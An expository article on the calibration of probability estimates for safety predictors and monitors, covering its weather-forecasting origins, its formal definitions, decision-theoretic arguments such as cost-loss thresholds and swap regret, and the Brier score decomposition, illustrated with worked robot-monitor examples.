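# Calibration of Probability Estimates and Its Use for Safety Predictors

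## What does it mean for a probability estimate to be calibrated?

Probability estimates from a forecaster or a computer program are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on some days and an 80 percent chance on others. His forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the first group of days and 80 percent of the second, and the match holds for every other probability he uses. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) treats calibration as a natural requirement wherever people want to interpret predictions as probabilities, in weather forecasting, machine learning and risk prediction.

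The same criterion applies to safety predictors, which report a probability that a case will end safely. The case might be a robot's trip across a warehouse or a language model's reply to a user. A safety predictor is called a safety monitor if it runs alongside a working system and can trigger a halt, a fallback or a review.

### Origin in weather forecasting

Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that some weather forecasts contained odds and probabilities more than 200 years ago, although meteorologists long credited W. E. Cooke, who wrote in 1906, with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked such probabilities against the weather by sorting 85 rain forecasts into five bands and giving the share of cases in each band in which rain fell. It rained no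 more than half the time in any band, including the one for forecasts of 80 to 100 percent. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

Forecasters at the Philadelphia office of the US Weather Bureau did much better. From February 1963 to January 1965 they attached a probability, mostly in steps of ten percentage points, to each forecast period. Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* gives the results for 1,462 forecasts made 12 to 24 hours ahead. Rain or snow fell in 28 of the 35 cases with an 80 percent forecast, or exactly 80 percent. It fell in 37 of the 61 cases with a 60 percent forecast, or 61 percent, and in 34 of the 41 with a 90 percent forecast, or 83 percent. Stallard calls an exact match "perfect reliability", and meteorologists still often say reliability where statisticians say calibration. According to *Probability forecasting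 in meteorology*, the national weather service began issuing rain probabilities to the public across the United States in 1965, and very large sets of checked forecasts have accumulated since.

### The definition

Let X stand for a case as the predictor meets it, for instance the last few seconds of images from a robot's camera. Let E be the event that the case ends safely, and let Y equal 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A predictor is a function f that turns X into an estimate p̂ = f(X) between 0 and 1. Since X varies from case to case, so does p̂. The predictor is calibrated when

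P(E | p̂ = p) = p for every value p that it reports.

A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability p that it reports, a fraction p of the cases given that probability end safely.

There is a shorter way to write the same condition. Y takes only the values 0 and 1, so its average over a group of cases is simply the share of the group that ends safely. That makes E[Y | p̂ = p] equal to P(E | p̂ = p), where E[·] denotes an average and has nothing to do with the event E, and the condition becomes

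E[Y | p̂] = p̂.

Suppose two monitors, A and B, each watch 1,000 episodes of a robot at work. Each reports a 0.99 probability of safety on 600 episodes, 0.90 on 300 and 0.50 on 100. Their episodes end as follows.

| Reported probability of safety | Episodes | Safe endings, monitor A | Safe endings, monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 594 (99%) | 582 (97%) |
| 0.90 | 300 | 270 (90%) | 240 (80%) |
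| 0.50 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 914 (91.4%) | 872 (87.2%) |

If we ignore sampling error and treat these shares as the true frequencies, Monitor A is calibrated, since its reported probability matches the frequency in every row. Monitor B is overconfident about safety, because its reports of 0.99 and 0.90 are higher than the observed frequencies. Its reports of 0.50 are accurate, but it is still not calibrated, because the definition covers every reported value.

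The gap at 0.99 is only two percentage points, but it means three times as many failures. Among the 600 episodes with a report of 0.99, 6 go wrong under monitor A and 18 under monitor B.

The same table also works for risk. If p̂ is the probability of safety, 1 − p̂ is the probability of failure, and

P(not E | 1 − p̂ = 1 − p) = 1 − P(E | p̂ = p).

The right-hand side equals 1 − p exactly when P(E | p̂ = p) = p. So an estimate is calibrated for safety if and only if its complement is calibrated for failure. For example, if Monitor A reports the risk of failure instead, its estimates become 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50, which match the observed failure rates of 6 in 600, 30 in 300 and 50 in 100 episodes.

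If a predictor is calibrated, its average estimate equals the base rate, which is the overall proportion of cases that end safely. This follows from averaging both sides of E[Y | p̂] = p̂ over all cases, which gives E[Y] = E[p̂]. For monitor A, both are 0.914. This equality is easy to check, but it doesn't show that a predictor is calibrated. For example, a predictor might assign 0.90 to half its cases and 0.50 to the other half, when 70 percent of each half end safely. Its average estimate of 0.70 matches the base rate, but both of its estimates are wrong.

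### Why several calibrated estimates can disagree

It is tempting to read "calibrated" as "correct", as if each case had one true probability of ending safely and a calibrated predictor had found it. The mathematics gives something weaker. Let Z be any body of information about a case, and let q = P(E | Z) be the true probability of a safe ending given that information. Then q is calibrated:

E[Y | q] = E[ E[Y | Z] | q ]
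= E[ q | q ] = q.

The first line holds because q depends only on Z, so we can average Y within each value of Z and then across all the values of Z that give the same q. The second holds because q is defined as E[Y | Z]. For example, suppose the cases with q = 0.9 are a mix of slow robots in crowded aisles and fast robots in empty ones. Each kind of case ends safely 90 percent of the time, so the mix does too.

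*Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) remarks that calibration draws much of its credibility from this fact: the true probability passes the test. But nothing in the proof restricts Z. It can be everything the robot's sensors record. It can also be nothing at all, in which case q is the base rate, the same number for every case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives just these two examples of perfect calibration, the true conditional probability and the constant base rate. (A constant report is of little use for telling cases apart.)

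Many calibrated predictors fall between these two. On monitor A's 1,000 episodes, a constant report of 0.914 is calibrated. A coarser monitor that cannot distinguish the 0.90 episodes from the 0.50 ones is also calibrated if it reports 0.80 for all 400, because 270 + 50 = 320 of them end safely. Each of the 100 episodes to which monitor A gives 0.50 therefore gets 0.80 from the coarser monitor and 0.914 from the constant report, even though all three predictors are calibrated.

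Two calibrated predictors can give different probabilities for the same event without contradiction, because each probability is the frequency in a different group of cases. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses rain as an example. One calibrated predictor can put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60 percent and another at 30 percent, because they average over different sets of days. Neither predictor has to be a coarser version of the other. A monitor that uses only the camera and one that uses only the battery log can both be calibrated, even though they sort the same episodes into overlapping groups and neither set of groups subdivides the other.

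A converse also holds. If p̂ is calibrated, then p̂ = P(E | p̂), so p̂ is the true probability of E given the predictor's own report. An estimate is therefore calibrated exactly when it is the true conditional probability of E given some information. Calibration does not determine how much information that is.

Gopalan and Hu explain calibration by imagining a second world with the same cases, in which each outcome is drawn at random, with the probability of "safe" equal to whatever the predictor reported. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if the pairs of report and outcome have the same distribution in the imagined world as in the real one. An observer who sees only reports and outcomes then cannot tell the two worlds apart. With the constant report of 0.914, this observer sees 91.4 percent safe outcomes in both. Someone who also sees the camera images could tell them apart,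 because failures in the real world cluster in certain kinds of episode rather than occurring at random as in the imagined one.

*Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) proves that a predictor matches the true probability given X if and only if it is calibrated and strictly monotonic, meaning that it gives a higher estimate whenever the true probability is higher. Neither property is enough alone. The constant predictor is not strictly monotonic, and neither is the coarse monitor, which gives the 0.90 and 0.50 episodes the same estimate. The theorem is hard to use as a practical test because people observe only whether each case ended safely, not the true probabilities.

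Robotics gives a further reason to speak of probability *given* some information. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses recent camera images to predict whether a small racing car will be on the track some steps later. If the car's motion is deterministic, its exact position and speed determine the outcome, so the true probability given the full state is 0 or 1. But the images do not reveal the full state. Many states fit the same images, and some of them lead off the track, so the goal is to estimate the probability that the car will be on the track given the images. A better camera would change this probability even if the car's state and motion were the same.

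### A predictor and a population

Every probability in the definition is a frequency over some population of cases. If the population changes, the frequencies change, even if the predictor stays the same. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) makes this explicit by defining perfect calibration *with respect to* a distribution, meaning which cases occur and how often.

The table also illustrates that whether a monitor is calibrated depends on the site where it is used. Monitors A and B report the same three values equally often, so they could be the same program running at two sites. In that case, the program is calibrated at the first site, where the floor is dry, but not at the second, where the floor is often wet. The images look much the same at both sites, but more of the episodes with a report of 0.99 end in a collision at the second.

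For a monitor of a physical system, the population can include things that no sensor shows. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, describe this population as an unknown distribution over the system's starting state, the laws of its motion and the way its sensors turn states into measurements. They define calibration for a fixed distribution, using the gap between each reported value p and the actual probability of the event. The monitor is perfectly calibrated when the largest gap is zero.

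Their work also illustrates that the event must be defined as carefully as the population. Their component monitors estimate the probability that an assumption behind a safety proof holds, such as an assumption about how the vehicle moves. Such a monitor can be perfectly calibrated for its assumption but miscalibrated for safety, because a vehicle may violate the assumption without coming to harm. The definition must also be clear about time. Mao and colleagues introduce their task as predicting whether the car will stay on the track for the next k frames, but their formal definition concerns its state k steps later. A car that leaves the track and returns before then is unsafe by the first definition and safe by the second, so an estimate calibrated for one event will generally not be calibrated for the other.

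### Calibration over a sequence of forecasts

Weather forecasters forecast tomorrow, see what happens, and forecast again, rather than drawing days at random from a population. The formal definition of calibration that grew out of their work is likewise based on a sequence of forecasts, which Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, takes to be long and "conceptually infinite". Dawid considers the days on which the forecast probability of rain was close to some value ω and finds the long-run proportion of those days on which it rained. Plotting that proportion against ω gives the forecaster's empirical calibration curve. The forecaster is empirically well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, so that the proportion equals ω throughout.

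This version needs no distribution over cases. A record of forecasts and outcomes is enough, and for Dawid that was an attraction. An earlier author, Roberts, had tried to define the "true" probability of rain on a given day as the frequency of rain on all days that are identical to it in every relevant respect. Dawid doubted that anyone could make such a selection in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on it. With a calibration curve they need not try. (When Dawid goes on to prove that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, the probabilities in the theorem are the forecaster's own beliefs.)

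For a finite record the condition can be exact. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, call the forecasts p₁, …, p_T perfectly calibrated for the outcomes x₁, …, x_T if, for every value α,

Σ (x_t − p_t) = 0, where the sum runs over the steps t with p_t = α.

In other words, among the steps with forecast α, exactly a fraction α of the outcomes are ones. Gopalan and Hu turn this into the population version by treating the T time steps as a population in which each step has equal weight. Monitor A's 1,000 episodes satisfy the condition in any order. When the cases are independent draws from one distribution, observed shares converge to probabilities as the record grows, so a predictor that is calibrated for the population is also calibrated in Dawid's sense over the long run. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*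 (2019) explains this link.

Over a finite run, a forecaster can report the true probabilities and still not be perfectly calibrated in hindsight. If a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times and the forecast for heads is always ½, the forecast is exactly right for the population of tosses, but the number of heads will typically differ from 500 by a dozen or so. Qiao and Zheng measure this miscalibration by the total amount the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. Over T tosses, it grows like √T for a forecaster who always reports ½. They prove that a forecaster can keep it to the order of (log T)^(3/2), which is far smaller for long runs, by moving later forecasts slightly away from the true probability to cancel earlier misses. They also note that in some settings, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated in hindsight only by sometimes reporting a value far from the true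 probability of the next outcome.

It therefore matters which version a claim of calibration refers to. The population version fits the work of Mao and colleagues, who deliberately take their test cases from independent runs of the car rather than from successive moments of one run. A monitor that keeps adjusting its reports in response to past failures is in the same position as the weather forecaster, so a well-calibrated record is weaker evidence that each of its reports was close to the true probability.

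### Probability of safety and confidence in a label

Many safety predictors begin as classifiers. A classifier outputs a label, "safe" or "unsafe", often with a number that expresses confidence in the label. Mao and colleagues distinguish a *safety label predictor*, which outputs 0 or 1, from a *safety chance predictor*, which estimates the probability that the system will be safe. A classifier's confidence number is a third kind of output, an estimate of the probability that the label is correct. For an "unsafe" label, that is the probability that the system will be unsafe.

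A classifier's confidence c in its label converts to an estimate p̂ of the probability of safety, where p̂ is c if the label is "safe" and 1 − c if it is "unsafe". The confidence can be calibrated even when p̂ is not. Suppose a classifier attaches confidence 0.9 to 200 cases, half of them labelled "safe" and half "unsafe". Of the 100 labelled "safe", 80 end safely, and all 100 labelled "unsafe" end badly. The classifier is right in 180 of the 200 cases, or 90 percent, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But that figure averages 80 percent accuracy on the "safe" labels with 100 percent on the "unsafe" ones. An operator who reads "safe, 0.9" as a 90 percent chance of safety would expect one in ten of those cases to end badly, when in fact one in five does.

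Conversely, if p̂ is calibrated for safety, the confidence is calibrated too. A fraction c of the cases with p̂ = c end safely, and a fraction c of the cases with p̂ = 1 − c end badly. Labelling each of these cases with the more probable outcome is therefore right with frequency c.

The two notions share vocabulary, so readers need to check which one a published result uses. The standard measure of miscalibration for classifiers compares average confidence with "accuracy", which normally means the share of correct labels. Mao and colleagues also use "accuracy" in their formula, but they define it as the share of cases with a safe outcome, which is what calibration for safety requires.

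## Why should a safety predictor be calibrated?

People use a safety predictor to decide whether a system should keep running. The main argument for calibration is that they can use a calibrated estimate in that decision as if it were the true probability, however they weigh the possible outcomes.

### The threshold rule

Suppose that halting costs C, whether or not the case would have ended badly, and that an unsafe outcome costs L if the system proceeds. Proceeding costs nothing if the case ends safely. If the probability of a safe ending is p, proceeding has an expected cost of (1 − p)L and halting costs C, so proceeding is cheaper when

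(1 − p)L < C, or equivalently p > 1 − C/L.

The operator knows only the estimate p̂. But if the predictor is calibrated, he can use p̂ in place of p and proceed whenever p̂ exceeds 1 − C/L.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to work by Ångström in 1922. In the weather version, a user protects against an adverse event, such as ice on a road, when its probability exceeds C/L. This is the same rule, because the probability of the adverse event is 1 − p̂. Richardson cites estimates of C/L of 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins and between 0.01 and 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft. At a ratio of 0.125, a highway authority should leave a road ungritted only if the probability that it stays free of ice is above 0.875.

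Now let halting cost 1 and an unsafe outcome cost 50, which puts the threshold at 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. Monitors A and B from the earlier table report only 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50, so an operator who trusts either of them proceeds on the 600 episodes with a report of 0.99 and halts the other 400. On those 600 he expects 6 failures, at a cost of 300, where halting would cost 600. Monitor A's episodes turn out just as he expects. With monitor B, 18 of the 600 fail, and proceeding costs 900. Over all 1,000 episodes the costs are:

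| Policy | Cost with monitor A | Cost with monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed only on reports of 0.99 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Halt every episode | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proceed on every episode | 4,300 | 6,400 |

An operator who trusts monitor B does worse than one who has no monitor and always halts. The threshold allows a risk of at most 0.02, but the true risk is 0.03 in episodes where monitor B's report is 0.99.

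The rule assumes that halting always prevents the harm. If the loss from halting an unsafe case is C′ instead of C, the same comparison gives a threshold of (L − C′)/(L − C′ + C). For example, if an emergency stop averts only half the harm, then C′ = 1 + 25 = 26 and the threshold falls from 0.98 to 24/25 = 0.96, so stopping is justified less often.

Richardson points out two further assumptions: that numbers can express the consequences, and that the user cares only about average cost in the long run. The second assumption fails for a company that a single serious accident would bankrupt. The usual remedy is to measure C and L in utility, or how much each consequence matters to the user, instead of in money. The threshold rule then has the same form, but someone still has to decide how much worse a collision is than a stop.

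### Risk budgets and changing costs

Calibrated estimates also add up. Each case contributes its risk, 1 − p̂, to the expected number of failures:

expected failures = Σ (1 − p̂), summed over the cases.

Monitor A's reports add up to 600 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.50 = 86, which is the number of failures in its record. Monitor B's reports also add up to 86, but 128 of its episodes fail.

An operator can therefore decide which episodes to allow by keeping the expected number of failures within a limit. If a warehouse tolerates 20 failures, it can allow all 600 of monitor A's episodes at 0.99, with 6 expected failures, and 140 of the episodes at 0.90, with another 14. This does not work with a predictor whose estimates match the base rate only on average. The earlier predictor reports 0.90 for half its cases and 0.50 for the rest, when 70 percent of each half end safely. Given 1,000 such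 cases, an operator who proceeds only with the 500 at 0.90 expects 50 failures and gets 150.

The sum is correct on average even if the failures are related, because expected values add even for dependent events. But related failures can make the daily total vary more. If one wet floor can cause a dozen collisions in an afternoon, some days will go far over budget and many will have no failures.

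When costs change, the operator can adjust the threshold without refitting the monitor or collecting new data. Suppose the warehouse fits its robots with soft bumpers and an unsafe outcome now costs 5 instead of 50. The threshold drops to 0.80, and monitor A's episodes at 0.90 become worth running, because their 30 failures cost 150, while halting all 300 episodes would cost 300. Two operators with different costs can also use the same monitor with different thresholds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for medicine, where the relative cost of a missed diagnosis and a false alarm often differs from what a model's developer assumed.

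### The calibrated counterpart

Monitor B did harm at one ratio of costs. *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (Seidenfeld, 1985) reports a theorem by Mark Schervish that covers every choice between two actions whose payoffs depend on whether the event occurs. The theorem compares a forecaster with its calibrated counterpart, which replaces each probability in the forecaster's record with the observed frequency of the event among the cases that received that probability. For monitor B, 0.99 becomes 0.97, 0.90 becomes 0.80 and 0.50 stays the same. According to the theorem, a user who had followed the counterpart would have done at least as well over the whole record as one who had followed the original forecasts.

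To prove this for the decision to halt, consider the n cases with a given report, and let q be the fraction that ended safely. Proceeding in all of them gives a loss of n(1 − q)L, and halting all of them gives a loss of nC. If the operator applies the threshold rule to q, he chooses the option with the smaller loss. If he applies it to the original report, he chooses one of the same two options, so he cannot do better. This holds for every report, and therefore for the total loss.

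With C = 1 and L = 50, monitor B's calibrated counterpart never reports more than 0.97, so the operator halts everything and his total loss is 1,000 instead of 1,300. At these values of C and L, calibration stops monitor B from doing harm but doesn't make it useful, because the operator's loss would also be 1,000 with no monitor.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, later set out a way to compare forecasters on a finite record that includes all simple two-action decisions as special cases. It also includes all proper scoring rules, which are scores whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what he believes. The two are closely related, as the Brier score (the mean of (p̂ − Y)²) illustrates. Let L = 1 and let C be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The operator halts when C < 1 − p̂. If the case would have ended safely, each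 halt wastes C, and the average waste is

∫₀^{1−p̂} C dC = (1 − p̂)²/2.

If the case ends badly, he loses 1 − C by proceeding when he should have halted, and the average loss is

∫_{1−p̂}^{1} (1 − C) dC = p̂²/2.

Either way, he loses half of (p̂ − Y)² compared with perfect foresight. So the Brier score is twice the average loss from halting decisions across all cost ratios. That average weights users who would halt only at a 90 percent risk of failure as heavily as those who would halt at 2 percent. Richardson's examples of real cost ratios are all low, and the ratios for safety decisions are probably low too.

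### Calibration and swap regret

Many decisions involve more than two options. An operator might slow the robot down, send it another way or call a supervisor. A predictor is safe to trust in every decision, however many options there are, if and only if it is calibrated.

A decision task consists of a set of actions and a payoff U(a, Y) for each action a and outcome Y. A user who trusts the predictor responds to a report of p by taking the action with the highest expected payoff when the probability of safety is p. His swap regret is the most he could have gained per case by replacing some of his actions with others, making the same replacement every time he took a given action. For example, he could have slowed down every time he proceeded. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that a predictor is calibrated if and only if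 a user who trusts it has zero swap regret in every decision task.

They credit it to *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997), a game theory paper about two players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and chooses the best reply. Play then approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which are patterns of play in which neither player could gain by replacing every instance of one of his moves with another move.

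Suppose first that the predictor is calibrated. The user may have taken an action a after several different reports, but a was the best response to each of them. Among the cases with report p, a fraction p ended safely, so no other action would have had a higher average payoff. Replacing a with another action in every case where the user took it therefore gains nothing, so swap regret is zero.

For the converse, suppose the predictor is not calibrated, so that at some report p the fraction of safe endings is q, and q ≠ p. (To keep things simple, let the predictor use only finitely many values.) Consider the task of naming a number a between 0 and 1 for a payoff of 1 − (a − Y)². If the probability of safety is p, the expected payoff is

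1 − (a − p)² − p(1 − p),

which is highest at a = p. A trusting user therefore just repeats the report. If he had named q wherever he named p, his average payoff in those cases would have been higher by (p − q)². His swap regret is positive, which completes the proof.

The proof needs a task with many actions because a task with two can hide the error. Suppose again that halting costs 1 and a failure costs 50. The predictor reports 0.99 for 600 episodes, of which 18 fail, and 0.999 for 1,400, of which none fail. The operator proceeds on all 2,000, at a total cost of 900. Halting them all would have cost 2,000, so he has no swap regret. Halting only the episodes at 0.99 would have cost 600, saving him 300. Swap regret doesn't include this saving because it allows only one replacement for each action, and he took the same action at both reports.

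### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure the loss report by report instead. For a fixed task, the loss is how much more per case the user would have received if someone had first replaced every report with the observed frequency, as in the calibrated counterpart. The calibration decision loss is the largest such loss over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly when the predictor is calibrated. It also equals the largest swap regret over all those tasks, because they include tasks like the one in the proof, with a separate action for every report.

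For monitor B, the worst task is one in which halting reduces the payoff by just over a tenth as much as a failure does. The threshold for proceeding is then just below 0.90, so the operator proceeds on the 300 episodes with a report of 0.90. If each failure reduces the total payoff by 1, the 60 failures among these episodes reduce it by 60, whereas halting on all 300 would have reduced it by about 30. The extra loss of about 30 averages 0.03 per episode over 1,000 episodes, or 0.033 after rescaling the payoffs to span 0 to 1. No operator with payoffs in that range can lose more than this by trusting monitor B instead of its calibrated counterpart.

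Miscalibration does not necessarily harm a particular operator. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of rain on half the days and 60 percent on the other half, but it rains on 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between report and frequency, is 0.2. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least half would act the same way on the correct numbers. Miscalibration harms a user with a single threshold only when the report and the true frequency fall on opposite sides of it. Someone who takes an umbrella only above 70 percent is harmed, because he leaves it at home on days when the true chance is 80 percent.

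Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. The loss can be far smaller than the error because no single threshold is close to every report. Suppose a predictor makes 100 forecasts at each of the values 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and every value is off by 0.1, so the expected calibration error is 0.1. A user whose threshold is 0.5 and who earns 1 for each correct choice loses at most 0.02 per case, since the error changes his action only when the report is near 0.5. A published calibration error can therefore greatly overstate the harm to users. The decision loss would be a better guide, but Bairaktari and colleagues explain that nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite sample without changing either the measure or the way people respond to the reports.

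A limit on the average error also leaves room for manipulation. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) considers a provider who supplies predictions to a trusting user, has different interests from the user and is allowed a small expected calibration error. When the provider's payoff depends only on what the user does, the provider does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and staying perfectly calibrated in between. Most thresholds for safety monitors are at the high end. A supplier who profits when robots keep moving, and who is allowed an error of up to 0.012, can report 0.99 for 60 percent of episodes when the true frequency is 0.97, since 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. These are monitor B's top reports, and they would make the operator proceed on 600 episodes that he should have halted.

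### Would a label or a ranking do?

A simpler predictor could output only "safe" or "unsafe". If it has one user with fixed costs, and it outputs "safe" exactly when the true probability of safety given its inputs exceeds his threshold, a probability would not improve his decision. But developers often judge labels by accuracy, the share that are correct. Flores and colleagues object that accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad. For monitor A, the more accurate labels have a much higher cost. Labelling the episodes at 0.99 and 0.90 "safe" and the rest "unsafe" is right 91.4 percent of the time and costs 1,900. Labelling only the episodes at 0.99 "safe" is right 67.4 percent of the time and costs 700.

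Richardson illustrates how a label can help some users but not others. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made yes/no forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain five days ahead. Users with a C/L of about 0.3 got up to 40 percent of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have given them, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Every user benefited more from probabilities based on an ensemble (a set of runs of the weather model). Some of that gain may come from the extra runs rather than from using probabilities. But Richardson also turned the same ensemble probabilities into yes/no forecasts, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and none of these thresholds helped as wide a range of users as letting each user choose their own.

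Probabilities may also be easier to get right than labels. Mao and colleagues found that over long horizons their predictors were better at giving calibrated chances of safety than at giving labels, and *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports the same result. This is probably because recent images often don't determine what will happen several seconds later. If half of the cars in such a position leave the track, any label is wrong half the time, but an estimate of 0.5 is correct. However, the comparison favors probabilities, because a predictor with no information about a case can stay calibrated by giving the base rate but has no similar way to give accurate labels.

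A ranking is a stronger alternative to calibrated probabilities. Its scores order cases by safety but are not meant as probabilities. If monitor A reported 3, 2 and 1 instead of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50, an operator with losses of 1 and 50 could test each threshold on past cases, find that proceeding only on a score of 3 gives the lowest total loss, and incur the same loss of 700.

Flores and colleagues accept that one fixed decision requires very little calibration. For a threshold of c, they require only that cases scored above c end safely at a rate higher than c, and that cases scored below c end safely at a rate lower than c. This amounts to having no swap regret in that one task, and it has the same weakness. The 2,000 episodes with reports of 0.99 and 0.999 pass the test, even though the operator could have saved 300.

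A ranking is also enough when capacity is fixed. If a supervisor has time to review 100 of monitor A's 1,000 episodes, he should take the 100 with the lowest scores, which include 50 of the 86 failures. Flores and colleagues note that measures of ranking became popular in settings like this, such as search engines that show a set number of results. But the warehouse cannot use a ranking alone to work out whether a second supervisor would be worth his salary, or how many failures to expect next month. When costs change, an operator with only a ranking has to tune again on old cases with known outcomes. If he prepares for any costs by working out how often each score was followed by a safe ending, he has recalibrated the predictor.

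The AUC, the standard measure of a ranking, cannot reveal miscalibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so it stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order. Flores and colleagues give an example of predicting hospital deaths among intensive care patients. A well-known severity score had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, yet its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for the African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for the Caucasian patients. They caution that the public data set is too small to support conclusions about hospitals in general, but the example shows that a score can rank patients well and still give badly miscalibrated probabilities.

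### Does the argument depend on hindsight?

The theorem compares a forecaster with its calibrated counterpart, but Seidenfeld objected that nobody can build that counterpart until the outcomes are known. The operator of monitor B needed to know before the 600 episodes ran that 0.99 meant 0.97, but he could only work that out from their outcomes.

Hindsight can make even a perfect predictor look bad. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a predictor that reports the true probability in every case, always between 1/3 and 2/3, and never reports the same value twice. Each reported value therefore applies to exactly one case, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1. The counterpart on this record is a list of what happened. It beats the true probabilities by at least 1/9 in the quadratic task, however long the record is, but it doesn't help predict the next case.

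But the operator can learn a correction such as "read 0.99 as 0.97" from one set of episodes and apply it to another. If the frequencies hold, the short proof of Schervish's theorem applies to the new episodes as well. Weather services do this routinely. Richardson writes that they can generally correct unreliable probabilities by relabelling them, after which users can take the forecasts at face value. Learning the correction requires many cases for each reported value, which the predictor that reports a new value every time does not supply. Tuning a threshold for a ranking also relies on past outcomes, so the objection gives no reason to prefer a ranking.

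Still, the reply changes what the argument establishes. Schervish separates two reasons for comparing forecasters, to find out who has done better so far and to decide who will do better in future, and warns that a method suited to one may not suit the other. A past record supports future use only if the new cases are like the old ones in the respects that matter. The operator has to judge this from what he knows about the floors, robots and people, because the record cannot show it. If monitor B's record comes from a wet floor and someone then dries the floor, a report of 0.99 may well mean 0.99 again. In that case, an operator who still reads it as 0.97 will halt 600 episodes that he should have let run.

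## What can a calibrated predictor still get wrong?

A predictor that reports the base rate for every case is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones. At monitor A's site, it would report 0.914 for all 1,000 episodes. If a failure costs 50 times as much as a halt, the operator halts every episode. If a failure costs 5 times as much, he lets every episode run, and the 86 failures cost as much as 430 halts. With monitor A, he would halt the 100 episodes at 0.50, reducing the total cost to that of 280 halts. A supervisor with time to review 100 episodes could expect to catch only 8 or 9 of the 86 failures, compared with 50 using monitor A.

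*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts aren't hard to produce if they don't have to contain any information. *Calibeating* gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on the wet days and 0 percent on the dry ones, and another gives 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps in deciding when to carry an umbrella. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call the constant forecaster useless "once we know" the base rate. That qualification matters a little, because a new operator who has no idea how often robots crash does learn something from the first report of 0.914, though nothing more from the other 999.

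### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the average of (p̂ − Y)², is sensitive both to miscalibration and to a failure to tell cases apart. To separate the two, let q be the frequency of safe endings among the cases that share a report, and let b be the base rate. The error in a report has two parts,

p̂ − Y = (p̂ − q) + (q − Y).

Squaring this and averaging over all cases gives

E[(p̂ − Y)²] = E[(p̂ − q)²] + E[(q − Y)²].

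The cross term vanishes because p̂ − q is the same for every case with a given report, and q − Y averages to zero over those cases. The same step works with b in place of p̂:

E[(b − Y)²] = E[(q − b)²] + E[(q − Y)²].

The left side is the Brier score of the constant forecaster, which equals b(1 − b). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

Brier score = E[(p̂ − q)²] − E[(q − b)²] + b(1 − b).

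The calibration term, E[(p̂ − q)²], is zero for a calibrated predictor. Resolution, E[(q − b)²], measures how far the frequencies at different reports lie from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. The last term, base-rate uncertainty, depends only on the cases. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms as differences between the scores of three forecasts: the one issued, the same forecast after recalibration, and the base rate. Recalibration improves the score by the calibration term, and the recalibrated forecast scores better than the base rate by the resolution.

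For monitor A, the base rate is 0.914 and the base-rate uncertainty is 0.914 × 0.086 = 0.0786. Its resolution is

0.6 × (0.99 − 0.914)² + 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.914)² + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.914)² = 0.0207,

so its Brier score is 0 − 0.0207 + 0.0786 = 0.0579. More than four fifths of the resolution comes from the 100 episodes at 0.50. The table adds the constant forecaster, the coarse monitor that reports 0.80 for every episode it cannot place at 0.99, a predictor with perfect foresight, and monitor B.

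| Predictor | Calibration term | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.914 | 0 | 0 | 0.0786 | 0.0786 |
| Coarse monitor | 0 | 0.0087 | 0.0786 | 0.0699 |
| Monitor A | 0 | 0.0207 | 0.0786 | 0.0579 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0.0786 | 0.0786 | 0 |
| Monitor B | 0.0032 | 0.0212 | 0.1116 | 0.0937 |

The first four predictors are all calibrated, and their scores range from the worst possible for a calibrated predictor on these episodes to the best possible for any predictor.

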